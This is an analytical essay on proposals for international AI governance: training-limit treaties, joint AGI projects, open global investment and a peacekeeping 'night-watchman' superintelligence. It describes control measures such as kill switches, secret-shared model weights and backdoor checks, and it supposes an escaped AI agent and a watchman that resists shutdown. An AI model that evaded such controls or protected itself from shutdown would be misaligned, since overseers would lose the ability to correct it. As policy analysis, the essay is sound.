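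The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. The computing power needed to train an AI system of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can seal a container of nuclear material and check later that nobody has opened it, but a chip is useful only while it is running, so inspectors have to know what it is doing. And while the nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons, a limit on training would most restrict the two countries with the most advanced AI.

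The greatest difference between the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an AI treaty may be how much failure the world could tolerate. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty, and most people still consider it fairly successful. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the rules would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed. Someone who thinks developers will probably be able to control superintelligence could accept a looser agreement that might only slow the race or keep dangerous models from terrorists.

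### Who would control the limits

The draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and approve amendments, and either country could veto any decision. Other member countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them.

Such a council could not easily punish its own members, because it could not formally find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement. The other country could still take Protective Actions on its own, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power. The treaty could therefore compel most smaller states, while the United States and China would comply mainly because each feared superintelligence or the other's reaction. Those fears might be enough in a trust dilemma, but probably not in a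 prisoner's dilemma.

The two leaders could also abuse their position together. They could agree to exempt a joint project of their own from the limits while continuing to use sanctions and military threats to keep everyone else within those limits, which would turn a ban on superintelligence into a joint monopoly on it. Rivalry between the two countries makes this unlikely, but the draft's voting rules would not prevent it.

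The vetoes could also keep the limits in place for too long. The draft has no end date. Even if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, a government that benefited from the ban could veto lifting it. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals was much easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 treaty had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw with six months' notice.

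Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the treaty's powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strong if the only alternative to the treaty is an uncontrolled race, but weaker if a less centralised treaty could also stop the race.

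*Article III* of a related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a less centralised body. A conference of all members would set policy, oversee the budget and elect the Executive Council. Smaller states would have a say, and members could replace a council that abused its position. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them, and without them the treaty would achieve very little.

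### Where things stand in December 2026

The institutions that exist are much weaker than any of these drafts.

| Body or initiative | What it can do | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess evidence and publish reports | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring all countries together to discuss AI | No |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Urge governments and companies to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity | No |
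| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views and warn of incidents | No |
| UN Security Council | Order sanctions or authorise force | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it |

The UN Security Council is the only one of these bodies with real power. It could in principle punish a small country for building a dangerous AI system, but not the United States or China, which both have a veto. After its September session on AI, the Council discussed new technologies again on 24 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

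The day before, Guterres had been in Bridgetown, where Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford these measures. He wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press states to meet that deadline.

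If states adopted everything on this list, they would have standards and some independent evaluation, but no limit on training and no stated penalty for refusing. That could help with unsafe products and with incidents that companies might otherwise hide, but it would not stop a race to superintelligence. Because the framework would have so little power, the risk of lock-in is also low, as long as the framework stays open to revision.

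The United States and China also agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, although their leaders' meeting in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still under development. The two governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

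An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel gives neither side a right to verify what the other says, so neither can use it to confirm that the other is exercising restraint.

### Why stronger agreements are hard to reach

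The US government opposes strong regulation of AI, especially by international bodies. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump rejects guardrails in public while officials discuss them in private. Private talks may be easier for him to accept because they create no global body and bind no one. A treaty like MIRI's would require the United States to give up its lead, let Chinese inspectors into its data centres and stop its companies from training better models.

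China would have to accept American inspectors in return, and it has its own reasons to limit their access. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think the talks give the US valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the US to attend, but it also gives China a reason to reveal as little as possible. The Baruch Plan faced the same problem with Soviet secrets. Devices that report only whether a cluster is breaking the rules could help, if both sides trusted them.

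Poorer countries have a different complaint, that others make the rules without them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. At Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips so that every country would have basic computing power. A treaty run by two governments would give poorer countries more reason to complain, but giving every country a veto would make inaction more likely. The conference in the related draft is a possible compromise if its members can decide by majority.

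Countries that buy AI also have some power. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to buy a foreign company's models only if they can cut them off in an emergency. President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. The European Union might be a large enough market to influence a large developer, but Barbados is too small.

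## A joint AGI project run by several governments

A treaty that limits training does not settle who will eventually build AGI, so some writers want governments to build it together. A regulator can forbid a dangerous system, but whoever runs the most advanced system decides what it does and who may use it. A joint project without close rivals could also pause for a few months at a dangerous point. No single country would control the result, which would matter most if the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, as MacAskill and Hadshar think possible.

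Governments could also combine a joint project with international regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together. An international agency would monitor each country's AI rules, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. The partnership would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries.

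### The Manhattan Project and CERN

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was so secret that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that if the United States raced for AGI, it could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of the technology. The paper adds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might create the rival that the United States feared.

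Member states jointly fund and govern CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar body for AI, controlled by European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. The main difficulty is secrecy. Particle physics research needs little of it, but an AGI project with staff from many countries would have to protect its model weights from spies.

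The European Union's efforts are more modest. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one advanced European model. The Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which will build an open model with over 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos want a research centre comparable to CERN, but their goal is for Europe not to depend on foreign AI. Such a centre would not stop anyone else from racing.

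### How Intelsat worked

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a less famous precedent, Intelsat, because they expect most uses of AGI to be commercial rather than military or scientific. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history.

In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing. His government wanted to win over developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich ones. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate. Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the public held the other half. The president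 appointed three of its 15 directors.

The United States left the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and paid for the satellite time they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Firms from member countries won contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

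Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If the Europeans still refused after 60 days, another 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

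Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a country with a large technological lead may still gain from partners, and that a small group can agree quickly if the leader keeps control of most decisions. The United States also has more reason to cooperate on AGI than it had on communications satellites, because it depends on allies for advanced chips. But AGI would have much greater military value, which would make governments more reluctant to share it.

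Intelsat is weakest as a precedent on enforcement. It did not stop the Soviet Union from launching a rival network in 1971, and did not need to, because the rival stayed small and endangered nobody. No member could have used Intelsat's satellites to dominate the others. Its voting rules worked well, but no government ever had as much to gain by breaking them as a member of a joint AGI project might.

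### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's detailed design. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise and would be useful if political opinion suddenly changed.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to making chips. So is Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely. China and Taiwan could join later as ordinary members.

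| Who holds the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Apparently |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the investor is a country |

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks it would be worthwhile because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down later without losing its lead.

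Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. This limit is 1,000 times the one in MIRI's draft treaty. To get approval, a developer would have to let overseers check that the model was not becoming able to automate much AI research. Companies could still build large models for other purposes.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it observed the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. The benefits are meant to give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or start a dangerous project.

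Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

MacAskill argues that the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips from a joint project. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI. He admits that such threats are far from current politics, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close. The United States would have to concede fairly little, since Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core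 idea as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions. But an administration that rejects a "globalist scheme" for AI would still have to let its allies block the release of an American-built system.

### Counting the votes

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

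Suppose countries buy all of the remaining 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, making 100 votes in total. With 52 of them, the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone. It can also block any decision, because the others together have only 48.

A major decision needs 66⅔ votes, so the United States, with 52, needs another 14⅔. All nine founders together have 67, just enough to pass it. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, each has just under 1.9 votes. If one of them refused, the other founders would need support from non-founders. But if all the founders agree, the other members' 33 votes are just too few to block them.

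The result changes if companies and individuals buy some of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes.

| Situation | Votes in total | US share | All founders' share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 67% | 14⅔ |
| Companies and individuals buy half of it | 88.5 | 59% | 76% | 7 |
| They buy all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 68% | 87% | None |

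The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself at the start, before anyone had bought shares, and also once private investors held 22 of the 23 points. In both cases, only the requirement for six founders would stop it from making major decisions alone. MacAskill includes this requirement in his main proposal but not in the draft treaty in his appendix. Under the draft, the United States could at first change the AI's values, or the treaty itself, without any other country's consent. The treaty could prevent this by adding the six-founder requirement, or by basing the two-thirds threshold on all equity rather than on votes.

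### Would the rules bind the United States?

Voting rules would not physically stop a government from seizing the data centres on its territory. MacAskill proposes the kill switches and divided model weights in case this happens.

The project could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among the founders using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The method hides the key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can recover the key, while five learn nothing about it. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, but any six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without the United States.

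Dividing the weights protects stored copies better than it protects a model in use, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run. A government that controlled the building where the model runs might copy the weights from the chips. Special hardware could make this harder, but that government would have plenty of time to attack it.

A kill switch that waits for a stop signal has a similar flaw, because the host could cut the cable carrying it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a better arrangement, in which data centres run only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. If nine founders each had a key and the centres needed at least four messages, any six founders could shut them down by staying silent. Cutting the cable would also stop the centres. The United States might still replace the equipment that checked the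 messages, but this would take time and the other founders might notice.

Letting each founder stop the whole project alone would be a stronger check, but one nervous government could then halt it. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches at all. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. That would limit what a treacherous host could seize from the others, but the host would still have its own chips.

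These controls would be most effective early on, when the United States would lose half of the project's computing power if it defected and would still depend on its allies for new chips. MacAskill's draft also says that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person, but this would help only if the other founders could check that the AI had not been secretly retrained.

### Democracies or all states?

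The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several countries a say. A country with a sixth of the world's people would receive only about 0.9% of the equity from the shares reserved for countries in good standing, though it could buy more if it could afford to. Without such purchases, the United States would have about 240 times as much equity per person as that country.

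In a Forethought note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar also defend a coalition of democracies on the grounds that a flourishing future needs many moral views. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million. Including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to keep one person's values from dominating. It does little to answer someone who thinks people have a right to a say in who governs them, because the coalition would still exclude billions.

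They also worry that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. They report that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The data apparently come from the 2023 survey covered in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), but that report gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries. The 64% may be an average weighted by population, which would be much higher than the median because support was 85% in India and 77% in Indonesia.

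The survey is weak evidence about how people would vote in a global institution, because Pew asked whether such a system would be good for respondents' own country, and few proposed one when asked how to improve their democracy. Support was also sizeable in likely founding countries. In the United Kingdom, 47% of people with below-median incomes favoured one of these systems, so a coalition of today's democracies would also need protection against its own members.

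In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar offer a simple model of that protection. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2*ⁿ*, or 0.16% with four leaders. If the requirement for six founders held, the chance would be about 0.006%. But if the United States could seize the project, only one leader would matter and the chance would be 20%. The model also assumes that leaders' ambitions are independent, although authoritarian movements can spread between countries.

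MacAskill and Hadshar reject one person, one vote because AGI could make rapid population growth possible. A country might create huge numbers of digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robots, to outvote the rest. Giving each country one vote would avoid this, but each person in about 100 small states would then have at least 100 times as much power as an American. They therefore prefer fixed, weighted votes, though they accept that the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

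China would be the hardest country to persuade to join. Even if it bought all the equity on sale, 23% of the total, it could not block a major decision alone. It might still join for the profits and technology, but if it stayed out, it would face a coalition with most of the chip supply chain and a plan to build superintelligence. A UN-led project might reassure China more, but MacAskill objects that such a project is less feasible, concedes more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

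### One project or several?

MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project to the feasible alternatives. Compared with a project run by the US government alone, it would put more limits on any one country's leaders and probably share the benefits more widely. It would also be slower, and more people could leak its secrets. If the US government was going to take over AGI development anyway, involving allies would probably be better, even with imperfect controls.

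Regulated private companies are a more serious alternative. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, including secretly training AI to obey its makers. They also compete to sell their systems, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI. A single project could promise outside scrutiny and wide access, but it could break those promises more easily than a company with competitors.

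Merging AGI projects might not slow the race. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, but China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to secure, but it would be a more valuable target.

Having several companies is less reassuring if AI research accelerates so fast that one company leaves the others behind. That company's chief executive or largest shareholders might then hold the power that a joint project would have divided among governments. The case for merging the projects depends heavily on how extreme the intelligence explosion is and whether ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. MacAskill has become more hesitant about a joint project since he first wrote the proposal, because he now considers both a milder explosion and a commercial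 solution to alignment more likely.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes sharing ownership through the stock market instead. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, can still stop unsafe work but promises not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom thinks well-tested property law may be more reliable than a new institution, and governments would not need to negotiate a treaty or raise all the money first. Rivals who owned shares would also have less reason to sabotage the project.

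He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Even if all Americans shared the national project equally, it would score about 0.96 on the Gini index of inequality. Global share ownership is also extremely unequal, but less so, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

Control could be more unequal than ownership. Bostrom's example includes three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had 1,000, the owners of that 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Everyone else could receive 99% of the profits and still have little influence over what the AI did. Bostrom says both votes and profits should ideally be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee it.

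Open investment alone would not end the race either. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several, and a single company would need governments to block or merge its competitors. He accepts that an intergovernmental project might have more legitimacy, and that China might be more willing to close its own projects for such a project than for an American company. Other countries might also prefer an intergovernmental project because the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

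The two plans give the United States different reasons not to seize the project. Under Bostrom's plan, rich and powerful Americans would own shares and lose money if their government broke its promises. Under MacAskill's plan, allies could withhold chips and shut down data centres. Governments could use both protections, since Bostrom's company could also place data centres abroad and give foreign governments shutdown keys. But shareholders would be a weak restraint on a president who could offer them a larger share of the project after seizing it.

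## A peacekeeping superintelligence and treaties enforced by AI

The safeguards on a joint project depend on governments that might break them. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025) proposes giving the minimum of global power to an artificial superintelligence (ASI) instead. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick made popular. This state only protects people from violence, theft and other violations of their rights, and keeps a monopoly of force so that it can continue to protect them. It doesn't run schools or pay pensions. Neyman's watchman would do a similar job for the whole world, mostly by protecting states from each other.

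### What the watchman would do

Neyman imagines several powers, such as the United States and China, racing to superintelligence as the conflict between them escalates. Within a year or two, the world goes from people making most important decisions with little help from AI to having superintelligence. Researchers have basically solved alignment, but the world is still dangerous. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could release a deadly virus. If only one or two powers have it, another might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement to build a watchman could end the race.

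The watchman would have these duties:

- stop invasions and mass killings, including genocide and bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national police;
- prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that could defy it;
- block premature claims to space, and other early lock-ins such as dictatorships that AI makes permanent;
- prevent extortion in negotiations between states;
- protect itself from shutdown or tampering, except through a procedure agreed in advance.

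Neyman expects the watchman would seldom have to use force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other great powers all its claims in Canada in return for the rest of the galaxy. Nobody should feel bound by such a treaty today, because its signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving up. One commenter replies that other countries would ignore the claim, as they ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided up the New World. That is a good answer to a claim that exists only on paper, but it doesn't work if the country making the claim already has robots there.

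Surveillance would be as light as possible. An army massing at a border is easy to see, and Neyman guesses that finding bioterrorists would not be very hard either. Another commenter points out that an AI inspector's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped after each search, leaving only a report on whether it found a weapon. But people would have good reason to doubt a promise to search only for bioweapons, and a government could later use the same searches for other purposes.

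A panel of people, AI systems or both could settle disputes about the rules, much as courts interpret laws. The founders could also tell the superintelligence to work out what a particular panel would decide, or what would be a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. Changing the superintelligence's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers.

### Treaties that armies cannot break

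Two states could also use AI to enforce a treaty without putting a superintelligence above them both. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill suggests that they could train an AGI to enforce the treaty and design all their military and police robots to obey the treaty. The robots would consult the AGI when its terms were unclear, and they would refuse if a president ordered an illegal attack.

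Each side would need proof that all of the other country's military and law-enforcement AI followed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, advances far enough for inspectors to understand an AGI's weights. Inspectors would also have to verify that the robots were running the weights they had examined, that later updates had not changed those weights, and that there were no undeclared forces.

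Suppose a country declares a million robots and secretly alters 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examined 1,000 at random would have a 37% chance of missing every altered one. They would have to examine about 4,600 to reduce that chance to below 1%, and this would still tell them nothing about a hidden factory. Verification is therefore much more practical if the forces that obey the treaty could easily defeat a small secret army.

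Neyman's plan needs similar proof about a single system. The powers would agree on a document that set out the watchman's duties. They would then check that the developers had trained the watchman to follow the document and had not hidden a backdoor, a secret way to make it behave differently. Neyman hopes for a process that the powers trust "mostly but not entirely". A government would probably accept much less doubt about a machine that could disarm it than about a trade agreement.

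MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides by sparing them war or economic conflict. Such treaties could last indefinitely, though they would not have to. A permanent treaty would bind people born long after the governments that signed it were gone.

### Dividing the watchman's power

Neyman also considers versions that need less trust in one system.

| Version | How it would work | Main difficulty |
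|---|---|---|
| Two watchmen | A Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies, and an American system oversees everyone else | They might fight each other |
| Separate duties | Different systems guard against biological attacks, control unsafe AI and negotiate between countries | A threat might fall between their duties |
| Checks and balances | One system decides what to do, another checks that this is within the rules, and another acts | They might share the same flaw |
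| Diplomacy | The AI mediates between states but has no forces | A determined aggressor could ignore it |

The United States and China might accept separate American and Chinese peacekeeping AIs more easily than a single shared one, but two systems could reproduce the rivalry they were meant to control. If the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese system might try to stop the American one. Diplomacy requires the least trust and creates the least danger of tyranny, but it offers little protection against a state that wants war.

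Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Every spacecraft sent to settle another star system would carry an AI watchman, because a distant government would learn of a crime far too late to prevent it. The paper explains that if all the watchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but giving them different designs would make it more likely that at least one had a serious flaw.

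If each design has a 1% chance of such a flaw, ten copies of one design have a 1% chance of all being flawed. With ten independent designs, there is almost no chance that all are flawed, but a 9.6% chance that at least one is. Using different designs is therefore safer if the world can survive one failure, but more dangerous if a single failure could destroy everything.

### Would it really lock in almost nothing?

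Neyman argues that a watchman would lock in almost nothing, because it would only keep the peace and leave larger questions until people were wiser and more secure. People could even form a world government, as long as nobody was forced to join. He accepts that a badly written set of duties could cause lock-in. Forethought says of its own proposal, "It's a lock-in event", and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only a narrow code. Correcting a mistake could also be extremely slow in space, since a colony two million light-years away would receive an amendment at least two million years after the vote.

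On Earth, Taiwan is a difficult case. Neyman thinks China might agree to a watchman only if the rules made an exception for Taiwan, an exception he would regret. The watchman would then permit an invasion, and the founders would still have to decide whether other countries could help Taiwan resist. If there were no exception, the watchman would protect Taiwan's separation from China for as long as it operated. A commenter asks what would happen if China sent police to arrest people there. To decide whether this was an invasion or ordinary policing, the watchman would have to take a position on whether Taiwan was part of China.

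A popular revolution would be even harder to handle. If a dictator's robots crushed an uprising without committing genocide, the ban on invasions would protect the dictator from foreign armies. Under the same ban, a watchman in 1778 might have turned back the French forces that helped the American colonies win their independence. The duty to prevent permanent dictatorship would favor acting against the dictator, but the watchman would then have to judge which governments were illegitimate and act against them, which goes far beyond keeping the peace. China's government would be unlikely to accept a watchman that might one day remove it.

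A state that wanted its own superintelligence would have to let the watchman supervise its training or audit the result. Neyman proposes that the watchman keep improving itself, so that it could safely allow others to build better systems too. The limit on their capability would rise, but no state could have a system strong enough to resist the watchman. The watchman would also have to stay aligned through every improvement. In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for its AI model, Claude, to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

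The amendment rule could itself lock in today's balance of power. Neyman would not name the United States and China in it, because they might not matter in 100 years. He credits Rose Hadshar with comparing this to an old treaty that still gave significant power to the Vatican. The UN Charter already has this problem, because it named five permanent members of the Security Council in 1945 and lets each of them block any amendment, including one to remove its own seat.

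Leaving out the names of the major powers does not settle which countries count as major powers. A test based on population could reward countries for creating digital citizens, and one based on wealth would favour the leaders in AI. Requiring a consensus also makes the rules hard to change. If five powers each had an 80% chance of supporting a necessary amendment, independently of the others, all five would support it only 33% of the time. Until they did, the watchman would keep enforcing the old rules on everyone.

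Neyman's claim is therefore fairly convincing about laws, beliefs and economies, which the watchman would mostly leave alone, but much less convincing about borders, governments and military power.

### Why powerful states might refuse

One commenter on Neyman's proposal argues that banning war would change every later negotiation, because states bargain knowing what they could do if talks failed. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is worth 60 to the stronger state (70 − 10) and 20 to the weaker one (30 − 10), so both would prefer any deal that gave the stronger state between 60 and 80. If the weaker state holds all the territory and the watchman bans war, the weaker state no longer has to give up anything, and the stronger state would be at least 60 worse off than under such a deal.

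The founders could win over the stronger state by giving it a share of the territory in advance. But they would have to settle the dispute before they built the watchman, and Neyman hoped to leave such questions until later. On Earth, they could start from existing property rights, but nobody owns other star systems, so there is no obvious starting point for dividing them.

Another commenter objects that a global body with a monopoly of force would be "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism", and prefers more freedom and better defensive technology. A possible answer is that an aligned AI might use its power only for its assigned purpose, which people have often failed to do. But researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave more generally. A third commenter takes this as evidence that a peacekeeping AI would probably acquire values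 beyond its duties. Checks and balances between AI systems would help only if the systems did not acquire the same values.

Another commenter suggests that if developers could solve alignment that well, they might do better to build an AI that made the world flourish. The case for a narrower aim is that the United States and China could both want to avoid a war but disagree about what a flourishing world looks like.

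Another reason for doubt is that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though they could have found people with little stake in their disputes. Once in power, a peacekeeping superintelligence would not need states to defer to it, because it could stop an invasion itself. But states would have to agree to create it while they could still refuse, and few would willingly give up invasion as a last resort.

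Neyman replies that the American states disagreed about slavery and representation when they wrote the US Constitution, but compromised because almost any union was better than none. But the Constitution also prevented Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and enslaved people had no say in that compromise. An exception for Taiwan could also harm people who had not agreed to it.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

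People in the AI industry have been arguing about whether to give AI this kind of authority. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people shared this view because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus. In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed AI developer who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity. The developer would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying.

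*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting on human control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

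Critics fear that handing over such decisions could lead people to give up control of society. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future.

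On the day Axios published Mills's report, Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by the report.

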